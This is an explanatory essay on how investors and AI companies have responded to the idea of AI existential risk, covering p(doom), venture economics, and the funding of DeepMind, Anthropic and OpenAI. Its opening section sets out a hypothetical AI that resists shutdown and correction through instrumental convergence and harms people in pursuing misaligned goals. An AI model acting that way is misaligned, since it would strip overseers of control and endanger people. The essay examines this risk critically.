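# How Silicon Valley's investors, engineers and companies have received the idea of AI existential risk

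## AI existential risk, its believers and the business of venture capital

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently collapse humanity's prospects. Around 2010, only a few researchers, philosophers and bloggers worried about it, and many of them knew each other through a single online forum. By 2026, the heads of large AI companies were giving odds on it in interviews, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was writing about it in the prospectus for its stock market listing. In Silicon Valley, the technology industry around San Francisco Bay, people have invested because of the idea, built products around it, taken sides over it and spent money to fight it. Understanding their actions requires some knowledge of the argument, the people who first believed it, and how venture capitalists make money.

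### The argument

The core of the case has four steps:

1. AI may come to exceed human ability.
2. Its goals may differ from ours.
3. It may resist correction.
4. The result may be irreversible.

The usual milestone for AI ability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The larger worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human work. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called this the nightmare scenario, because the process could move too fast for anyone to contain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, but those answers predate the advances of 2026. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI,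 which sells AI models, said that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

The step about goals follows from how developers make these systems. They train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing its goals down line by line, and then see how it behaves. The model may have learned to pursue whatever earned the reward, which is not always what the trainers had in mind. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers and users intend, and is also the name of the research field that works on this. A common objection is that software doesn't want anything. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, made roughly that objection in January 2025. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, now counts it among the first objections people raise, to which there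 have long been replies. The usual reply is that a system only needs to steer towards an outcome, as a chess program does when it takes your queen without having desires in the human sense.

Such a system would resist correction because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The system only has to plan well enough to predict that shutdown would get in the way, so it needs no survival instinct. Experts disagree sharply about whether shutdown would always be possible. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Average agreement on a five-point scale was 2.93 among academics and 1.29 among safety researchers. Some 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and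 the least worried knew least about it. Field takes this as a sign that better explanation would help, but it may be that people who already worry read the literature. Either way, the sample is weak, because only one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

The last step in the argument, that the failure could be irreversible, explains the urgency. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they might not survive this one. An AI system could cause extinction without malice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that human bodies are useful matter and that people depend on many more resources nearby, so a system with other plans for those resources could wipe people out. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. The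 title of his essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), suggests a further difficulty, since decisive evidence may come only with the disaster. An irreversible outcome need not involve extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

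Each step depends on the ones before it, so small disagreements compound. If someone gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall probability is about 6%, compared with 66% if they give each step 90%.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Two overlapping communities took this argument seriously before the industry did. One, the rationalists, formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009 for essays on reasoning, probability and AI. In 2000, he had helped found the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

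Effective altruism (EA), which grew up in large part among philosophers at Oxford, uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Its supporters came to rank AI risk among their main causes through a kind of expected-value calculation. Gowers repeats it when he says that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticize such reasoning in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, arguing that once future generations are counted, even a guessed 1% risk outweighs any harm to people alive today. That is a fair objection to calculations that include future generations, but Gowers reaches his large figure by counting only people alive today.

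The Singularity Institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, according to Ruby's *The SF Bay Area*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum. The page quotes the institute's announcement, which gave better contact with donors as one reason for the move. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism, finished moving there from New York in 2013. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came in 2016 and left for Britain three years later. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* attributes the area's hub of such organisations to founder effects, meaning that early organisations settled there and others followed.

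People then moved in together. In 2017 one blogger advertised a three-bedroom house on Ward Street in Berkeley, at $4,100 a month, to anyone "rationalist-adjacent". *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025) describes group houses in New York and Boston, as well as one in Oakland where the first international EA summit took place in 2013. In 2015 the EA movement held its largest conference of the year in Mountain View, in the middle of Silicon Valley, with Elon Musk among the speakers. By 2025 the rationalists had Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where they regularly met technology figures. Ruby collects complaints from newcomers who had come for a community and found a few well-connected people whom everybody else was trying to see.

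Metz calls Lighthaven a temple. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD told Metz that this religious framing was editorialising in a news article. The location mattered because believers, donors and AI engineers could meet there without a formal introduction.

### What p(doom) measures

Both communities like to put numbers on beliefs, and they use p(doom) to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists p(doom) values of above 0% for Altman, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, and above 95% for Yudkowsky.

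These people are answering different questions. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios points out, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Amodei's figure, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, covers something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", whether through misuse by people and states or through failures of the model itself. That is a much broader range of outcomes than the four-step argument's conclusion.

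Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers, asked in 2023 about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% when asked nearly the same question before the event began. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap.

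In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against relying on such estimates. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no comparable records exist for human extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because physics links frequent small impacts to rare large ones, but there is no such theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and their estimates vary widely. Even after months of trying to persuade each other in a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction through AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38%.

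Track records can't settle who is right, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and an otherwise identical one who never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better. They also suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

All this is a strong objection to treating p(doom) as a measurement. But it gives no reason to think the risk is small, and anyone deciding whether to fund or build AI acts on some view of the odds, whether or not they state a percentage. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave an estimate of 10–20% and told CNN that anyone giving such estimates was "really just making a wild guess". On that reading, p(doom) shows how worried a person claims to be. People give up nothing by making that claim, which is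 a problem when they also have shares to sell.

### How a venture fund makes money

Venture capitalists buy shares in young private companies, mostly with other people's money, and wait years to sell. Many of them say that in a good portfolio a third of the companies fail, a third return the money invested and a third do well. Levine, a venture capitalist who had used that rule, gave it up in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (2014) after seeing a study by the investment firm Correlation Ventures of some 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2014. *The Tail That Wags the Dog*, an investor's memo, reports that 65% of those financings lost money and about 0.5% returned at least fifty times their cost.

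Take a fund of $100 million that puts $5 million into each of 20 companies.

| Companies | Each returns | The fund receives |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | nothing | $0 |
| 4 | its cost | $20 million |
| 2 | 3 times its cost | $30 million |
| 1 | 50 times its cost | $250 million |
| 20 in all | | $300 million |

The fund triples its money before fees, and one company supplies five-sixths of the proceeds. The other 19 turn $95 million into $50 million. If the winner had returned five times its cost, still a good result, the fund would have lost a quarter of its capital. The fund is also lucky, because if 0.5% of investments return fifty times their cost, twenty random picks have only about a 10% chance of including one.

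Now suppose two founders ask for money. One has an 80% chance of doubling it, which is worth 1.6 times the stake on average. The other will fail 96 times in 100 and otherwise return it fiftyfold, worth 2 times on average. A bank would much prefer the first. A venture investor leans towards the second, because the most any one company can lose is the stake. Even so, twenty bets like the second would miss every time in 44% of cases. a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* names this pattern after the baseball player and stresses how hard it is for people to accept, since losses hurt more than equal gains please. (a16z is the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.)

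CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026) argues that investors overrate the search for giant winners and would gain more from paying less and avoiding failures. Its model portfolio of 100 investments contains one fiftyfold winner, which contributes less than a quarter of the $217 million that the listed outcomes add up to (the stated total is $260 million). How much giant winners dominate returns depends on the portfolio, but the price paid always matters. Investors who buy into an AI company at a valuation of $100 billion need it to reach $5 trillion for a fiftyfold return, even if it never issues another share.

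A forecast of AGI suits venture capital very well. A machine that could do most intellectual work would have a market comparable to the wages people now earn for that work, so even a small chance of owning part of it can justify a large investment. Maréchal (2026), a hostile critic, says in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that much of SpaceX's pitch to investors in its June 2026 flotation rested on the claim that AGI or something beyond it was close.

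A warning of extinction need not make an AI company less attractive financially. Suppose an investor is choosing between shares in the company and a government bond, and let *d* be the probability of catastrophe. Both would be worthless after a catastrophe, so the risk multiplies both expected payoffs by 1 − *d*, and the better choice is the same whether *d* is 1% or 50%. Loi and colleagues similarly argue that the profits are safe if AI stays controllable and irrelevant if it doesn't. A warning may even help attract investment, since only a very capable system could be that dangerous.

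The cancellation does not hold in some cases. An investor who thinks the investment itself raises *d*, and who cares about more than money, has a reason not to invest. One who thinks fear of AI will bring lawsuits, delays or bans will expect lower returns in the futures where everyone survives. And a person who expects the world to end soon might prefer to spend the money now.

### Four kinds of reception, and a test of cost

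An investor or a company can treat existential risk as a reason to invest in AI. They may think that anything powerful enough to be dangerous must be valuable, or that careful people should build AI before careless people do.

AI safety can also become a product requirement. A customer who gives an AI agent access to company email and bank accounts wants it to follow instructions and stop when told, whatever the customer thinks about extinction. Alignment research can help make agents behave this way, so ordinary sales can fund work that researchers began for other reasons.

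Group identity also plays a part. Field describes an online debate that has turned tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports the philosopher Émile P. Torres's view that the debate is a "clash of eschatologies" between two branches of one futuristic faith. One branch includes effective accelerationism, an online movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Investors have joined both sides. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (December 2023) noted that the incentives of investors on the two sides were more alike than their feud suggested, and that a venture firm announcing its values is always also advertising to start-ups.

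Finally, belief in AI existential risk can threaten investors' returns. Even if an investor thinks the danger is imaginary, legislators who take it seriously could pass rules that delay a release or make a company liable for damage.

People's statements rarely distinguish these motives, because a sincere believer and a good salesman can give the same speech. Conduct is better evidence, and the test is whether the actor accepted a foreseeable loss that someone without the belief would have avoided. Buying shares in a promising AI company at the market price fails this test, however frightened the buyer, because an unworried investor would want them too. Holding back a finished product while rivals sell theirs passes if the delay has no ordinary commercial reason. A bet that merely turned out badly does not count, nor does a sacrifice that was likely from the start to be made up for by publicity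 or recruitment.

Someone may risk a fortune on the belief that AGI is near without thinking it is dangerous, so the investment doesn't by itself show that they believe in existential risk.

The test can't show whether the belief is true, since people have made sacrifices for false beliefs. Nor does the absence of a sacrifice prove insincerity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) observes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have put the risk at about 10–25% and continue to build AI at full speed. Someone who only finds the story convenient might do this, but so might someone who thinks that AI is coming anyway and that their own company will handle it better than the others. The test can't distinguish between the two, and the person may not know which they are. An apparent sacrifice can also have several causes at once, such as fear of a lawsuit or a quarrel with a colleague. Its size can mislead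 too, because a million dollars matters far less to a billionaire than to an engineer. And the test always depends on what the same actor would have done without the belief, which one has to infer from what rivals did in a similar position.

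## Investors who backed DeepMind and Anthropic because they feared AI

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to build AGI, raised some of its early money from people who thought AGI might be a catastrophe. Anthropic did the same in 2021. Buying the shares was no sacrifice, so the investments don't prove much about what the investors believed. But these investors also claimed that their money would make the companies safer than other investors' money would, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on whether it did.

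### How DeepMind found its money

In 2006 Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on machines smarter than people. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was also an important early donor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and one of the few rich people at the time who would have listened to a plan for AGI. Demis Hassabis, a chess master with a doctorate in neuroscience who had just co-founded DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 summit and went to a party at Thiel's home.

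According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relays a New York Times report, Hassabis decided to get Thiel's attention with chess. He told Thiel that the best players understood the particular strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel and his venture firm, Founders Fund, gave DeepMind its first major investment.

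That account of Thiel's investment in DeepMind doesn't include fear as a motive. He knew the argument that AI could cause extinction, because he had funded the institute making it, but merely thinking AGI was possible gave an investor reason enough to buy. By the 2020s he was lecturing against people who wanted to slow AI down.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, is a much better example of a worried investor. In April 2026 he told Steve Hsu, a physicist and host of the podcast *Manifold*, that he had come across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008 and had written his own software to put them in order. Tallinn and Yudkowsky met in March 2009 and talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*.

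Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn worry about AI. The order of events matters because a shareholder who starts talking about the awesome power of his company's technology may be trying to raise the value of his shares. In Tallinn's own account, which is more detailed, he was already worried a year before DeepMind existed.

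He missed DeepMind's first round, but his fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake would have been worth about £4 million at the £400 million Google reportedly paid in 2014. He also sat on DeepMind's board, which gave him far more access than a 1% holding normally would.

Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind. Fortune (2017) reported that he did so because he worried about AI turning on its creators, and that he said he wasn't after a profit. Musk had told CNBC in 2014 that he liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on" in AI. Google had already bought out DeepMind's shareholders by then, so he risked nothing by saying this. Still, a small stake can give an investor what he described, early knowledge of what the company is doing.

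### Did the warnings speed AGI up?

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman's claim about DeepMind is easy to believe, since Yudkowsky had helped start the conference where Hassabis spoke, and Thiel was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute. "More than anyone else" is harder to accept, because so much of the progress came from researchers who had never read Yudkowsky and from companies that paid for the computers. Altman was also answering one of his industry's harshest critics, and may have enjoyed the irony.

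Warnings about AGI could plausibly encourage people to build it. A person who warns about AGI claims both that someone could build it and that it would be dangerous. Listeners may accept only the first claim, or they may accept both and conclude that they had better build it themselves.

Yudkowsky opposed speeding up AI development. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, because he expected that a superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would kill everyone. If Altman had his facts right, some of the most effective early warnings did harm by Yudkowsky's own standard. The warnings could still be true, and it is hard to see how anyone could have recruited researchers to work on the danger without telling people that AGI was possible.

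### What Google promised

As part of its 2014 purchase of DeepMind, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of its AI technology. The public learned of the board only through a leak to the news site The Information. Three years later, a Guardian article republished by the Oxford Martin School reported that DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, then said that the board dealt with the ethics of AGI, which he treated as a problem for the next 10 to 30 years. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* noted that the board remained secret even after DeepMind created a second, public group.

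At least one meeting did take place, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Sebastian Mallaby describes it in *The Infinity Machine*, his book on Hassabis and DeepMind, and a LessWrong *Book review* quotes the passage. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended as guests and heard DeepMind's plans. Then, in Mallaby's words, they "used what they had heard to double-cross [Hassabis]" by helping to found OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best AI developers into a single team, and the creation of a well-funded rival ended that hope.

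Mallaby gives Hassabis's side. Musk had his own reason for distrust, because Google's co-founder Larry Page had told him that worrying about AI replacing humanity was "speciesist". By either account, the only safety board meeting that outsiders know much about helped start an AI race.

Hassabis has said that the sale agreement also barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, a promise that lasted longer than the first. In February 2025 he co-wrote the post in which Google dropped its general bans on AI for weapons and surveillance, and in 2026 Google signed a contract with the Pentagon.

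In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at the company, describes how he sent Hassabis 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight rules. Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, who never replied. Turner left in June 2026 and called DeepMind's experiment in governance a failure.

Hassabis told his biographer that he first wanted safeguards that didn't depend on trusting anyone, but later decided it was more useful to build trust and have a seat at the table. Turner asks what that seat has achieved, but acknowledges that it may have prevented something worse. Turner is a party to the dispute, which concerns military contracts rather than extinction. The case is still a fair test of a promise made when a company is sold, because keeping this one would have meant turning down a customer.

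Once DeepMind's early investors had sold their shares to Google, they had no votes, and anything they had wanted from the company depended on Google's goodwill. Venture investors normally plan to sell, so an investor worried about AI has to secure lasting protections before the sale.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

Anthropic's founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI partly because they thought it gave too little attention to safety. On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a start-up's first large round of outside investment. Tallinn led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the biggest donors to effective altruism; the former Google CEO Eric Schmidt; the investor James McClave; and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The money was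 to fund research that needs a lot of computing, and Dario Amodei said he expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term".

Tallinn had contacted Amodei as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI. He told Semafor that he was glad to see a company focused on safety, but also thought "this is proliferation", since one more competitor might make everyone move faster. He turned down a board seat because, as he told Hsu, he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded that campaigns on AI risk. He argued instead for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of Yudkowsky's institute.

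In 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees, raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the CEO of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the best-known young donor in effective altruism, led the round. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part, as did Tallinn.

FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, some 70% of what the company had raised in the two rounds. FTX's shares carried no votes, so the largest investor with ties to the safety movement had no formal means of making the company safer.

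FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for misusing customers' deposits. Because he was spending other people's money, the size of his investment is weak evidence of how strongly he held his belief.

FTX's administrators had customers to repay, so in 2024 they sold the bankrupt company's Anthropic shares for more than twice what FTX had paid. They would have got far more by waiting, because Anthropic's valuation has risen since then. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, for example, even a holding diluted to 3% would be worth $30 billion, sixty times what FTX paid.

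### Displacing "money that doesn't care"

Tallinn, who fears AI, told Semafor that he invested in it because he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". If a company is going to raise a certain sum anyway, each dollar from a worried investor replaces one from an indifferent investor, so the company is no bigger and has a more careful owner.

Let *I* be the sum that the worried investor puts in, and *d* the share of it that others would have supplied anyway. The net new capital is *I*(1 − *d*). For an investment of $100 million:

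| *d* | Net new capital for the company | Net new capital for all AI companies, if half the displaced money goes to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 0.5 | $50 million | $75 million |
| 1 | $0 | $50 million |

The right-hand column accounts for displaced money that goes to other AI companies, since a venture fund that misses out on one may well invest in another. If a fraction *r* of the displaced money does so, the industry as a whole gains *I*(1 − *d* + *dr*), and the worried investor has paid for some acceleration even when *d* is 1.

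The concessions an investor can win also depend on *d*. If *d* is 0, the founders have no other source of funding, so the investor can demand board seats, a veto over releases or a binding promise to stop under certain conditions, and will probably get them. But the company would not exist without this investor, so declining to invest would have been the more certain protection.

At 0.5, the founders could start without the investor on half the budget, but they would concede something to double it. The investor would gain that concession by funding $50 million of extra AI development.

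When *d* is 1, the investor adds nothing to the company's budget and has no bargaining power, because founders who dislike the conditions can take the same sum from someone else. The investor still gets what any shareholder gets, such as information, a share of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them. Any gain for safety comes from using these differently than an indifferent investor would have.

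So the argument is easiest to defend when the money buys the least influence. An exception may be when founders prefer worried investors and give up something to have them. Tallinn thinks this happened at Anthropic. In replies to a critic on LessWrong in 2025, he wrote that the founders could have raised as much from venture firms, perhaps at a better valuation, but hadn't wanted the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If he's right, the founders gave something up for the sake of safety. But then they already wanted what Tallinn wanted, and he was protecting their intentions more than changing them.

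The formula also leaves out time. If others would have supplied the full $100 million nine months later, *d* is 1, but the investment still gave the company a nine-month head start, which could matter a great deal in a race.

### Would the money have come anyway?

Critics of these investors mostly disagree with them about *d*. The LessWrong critic argued that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that the safety community should have agreed not to help start another AGI company. Tallinn replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did other companies founded by former OpenAI employees. The critic largely conceded this point. Even in 2021, before ChatGPT, such a team could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars.

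For Anthropic, then, *d* was probably high. The evidence is indirect, and what investors were willing to pay after ChatGPT's release shows little about what they would have paid before it. But the team had worked on GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time.

In 2010, by contrast, DeepMind was an unknown company with a goal that most investors thought absurd, and Hassabis had gone to a particular party to find one of the few who didn't. For that first round *d* may have been close to 0. Here the charge that people from the safety movement sped up AGI is strongest, and the reply that able founders always find money is weakest. Much of the responsibility would belong to Thiel, who doesn't seem to have invested out of fear, and rather little to Tallinn, who came in later with a small stake.

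Tallinn told Hsu that Hassabis had once planned to build a large lead, then stop and use that lead to make AI safe. In Tallinn's telling, the plan failed when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and Musk's company xAI. None of them is now far enough ahead to pause without dropping out of the race. Tallinn therefore invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that, by his own account, made the safer plan impossible. He can answer that OpenAI had already ruined the plan by 2021. That seems right, although each further competitor makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

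Tallinn did accept that the criticism was fair if he thought of himself as choosing a policy for everyone who reasons the way he does. Suppose a company asks ten worried investors for $10 million each, and each expects the other nine to cover for anyone who refuses. Each can truthfully say that *d* is 1. But if all ten refuse for that reason, the company is $100 million short and has to raise the money from people who don't care about the risk.

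Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose design for digital money preceded Bitcoin, turned down an opportunity to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or be personally involved in something he thought raised the risk, and he worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. His decision wasn't based on the reasoning about shared policies, which he suspects hardly applies to human beings. His refusal comes closer to passing the test of cost than any of the investments do, because he gave up shares that were already a good prospect, given the start-up's well-known team.

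Tallinn says he also hesitated over whether investing would signal approval, and that he discussed this with Yudkowsky around that time. He invested, and in 2025 he still didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

### What influence Tallinn had

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. None of the AI companies Tallinn had funded, including Anthropic, signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn said. He complained that people who were worried in private avoided any public step to address the problem.

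He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, and credited it with holding back its Claude chatbot to deal with safety concerns. But he doubted that anyone should be building such systems. By then he wanted governments to cap the computing power companies may use to train a model, a limit that would apply regardless of who owned the company.

Three years later Tallinn was a little more hopeful. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model, and he told Hsu that this was the first serious counterexample to the rule that AI companies won't restrain themselves. Asked whether he had played a part in the decision, he said he hadn't, at least not directly. Each stakeholder had less of a voice as the company grew, he said, and events moved too fast to follow from outside San Francisco. He didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want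 to do.

He may be understating his influence. Years of conversations with founders can affect a decision without anyone being able to say when, and an investor who is friendly with the heads of several AI companies has reason to play down his influence over them. But he gives no example of an AI company acting more safely because he was a shareholder, and he would have good reason to mention one.

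Investors who feared AI may also have given Anthropic a reputation for caution that helped it compete, which money from other investors couldn't have done. Tallinn told Hsu that a leader who acknowledges existential risk has more legitimacy with AI researchers, many of whom take the risk seriously. He saw the enormous sums Mark Zuckerberg had paid for AI talent at Meta as some evidence that dismissing the risk makes hiring more expensive. In 2025 he had said that pointing to investors who shared its aims might have helped Anthropic make its first hires, though he wasn't sure. If it did, the formula understates how much these investors accelerated AI, because it counts only the money they invested.

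### Spending the profits on safety

By 2025 Tallinn defended his AI investments less by pointing to his influence than by explaining what he did with the gains. He wrote that his rough policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gives away more as he gets richer. If AI advances quickly, his shares rise in value just as safety work becomes more urgent, which makes the investment a kind of insurance.

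This argument doesn't depend on a company listening to its shareholders, and it is strongest when *d* is 1, because the profits would otherwise have gone to someone who spent them on other things. Its weakness is timing. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn admitted that his policy doesn't work well if AGI arrives very soon.

The sums he gives are large for the field. Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the main channels for his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says about half of his giving isn't on that list. In his interview with Hsu, he estimated that spending on AI safety was no more than $1 billion a year, compared with about $1 trillion for building and training AI. On those estimates, $41 million is at least 4% of yearly spending on safety and about 0.004% of spending on AI. A dollar moved from AI development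 to safety could therefore matter a good deal more to safety than to development.

Tallinn told Hsu that much of the safety community's technical research has ended up helping companies make AI more capable. He uses the term "sign uncertainties" to mean that a donor can be fairly confident of having an effect but much less confident that the effect is good.

The gifts are still the best evidence of what Tallinn believes, because he received no shares in return. Kahn reports one borderline case, in which Tallinn already owned just under 9% of the recipient, a London company called Faculty AI. In 2018 and 2020 he gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $750,000 for research on making AI fairer and easier to understand. Even if each dollar had raised Faculty's value by a dollar, his shares would have gained less than $70,000. He had no commercial reason to make the gift, and he told Kahn that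 the same research might make it safer to deploy something smarter than people.

### The worried investors lose their place

By the spring of 2023 Google had put $300 million into Anthropic, Semafor reported. That was more than twice the total raised in the round Tallinn had led two years earlier. Amazon began committing billions in September, and could expect to get some of that money back because it sells computing power to AI companies. Both companies had commercial reasons to want a share in a leading AI developer that was also a large customer for their data centres, whatever they believed about extinction.

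Ordinary venture firms also invested. When Anthropic announced its third funding round in 2023, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who specialised in fast-growing software companies, joined the board. She praised the company's mission to build "reliable and honest AI systems", qualities that also appeal to ordinary customers.

In replies on LessWrong, Tallinn offered an explanation for why so few of these investors share his fears. He said he couldn't remember a case outside AI in which he had worried that a start-up might do more harm than good. Venture capitalists spend their careers assuming that new companies benefit the world, and he thinks most hold that assumption too firmly to make an exception for AI. He also thinks a fund manager who admits being unsure whether the fund's investments help or harm the world will find it harder to raise money.

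## How beliefs about AGI shaped OpenAI's investment terms

OpenAI's founders wrote their beliefs about AGI into the company's legal documents, whereas the worried investors in DeepMind and Anthropic depended mostly on the goodwill of those companies' founders. For several years OpenAI's investors accepted a limit on their profits and a board whose first duty was to humanity, while its largest backer, Microsoft, held a licence that excluded AGI. Most of those terms were no longer in force by the spring of 2026.

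### A nonprofit to compete with Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, in which case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many such emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

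Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the year before OpenAI launched. In February 2016, two months after the launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of having a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April he said the founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI.

The emails are mostly about who would own AGI, and less about whether anyone could control it. They do mention extinction, and Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Fear of a monopoly and fear of losing control call for different responses, because a second AGI developer makes a monopoly less likely but worsens a race to build something uncontrollable. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger from AI.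 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to the other founders that the company should become less open as AGI approached, and that sharing everything was meanwhile the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

The early researchers gave up money to join. Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, which he valued at roughly another $260,000. One researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Their willingness to accept less money is evidence that they believed in the project, though some may have come mainly to work with the other researchers.

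Musk gave money without receiving shares. He wanted the launch announcement to mention $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Altman asked him in February 2016 for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails, an archive of trial exhibits. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk gave $38 million in all.

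By 2017 the founders had decided that donations would not be enough. OpenAI (2024) published some of their emails, which it selected to answer Musk's lawsuit. In one, Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year, though he thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. In another, Brockman reported that the people they had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

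The founders agreed to set up a for-profit company, then fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control and the title of CEO. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from raising the problem sooner.

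That email is better evidence than anything OpenAI wrote for the public, because the two founders who wrote it were privately admitting mixed motives and risking the loss of their largest donor. They had been ready to accept Musk's terms until they thought about what control of AGI would mean, which suggests that their refusal went beyond founders' usual reluctance to give up control. Musk broke off the talks within minutes and left the board in February 2018.

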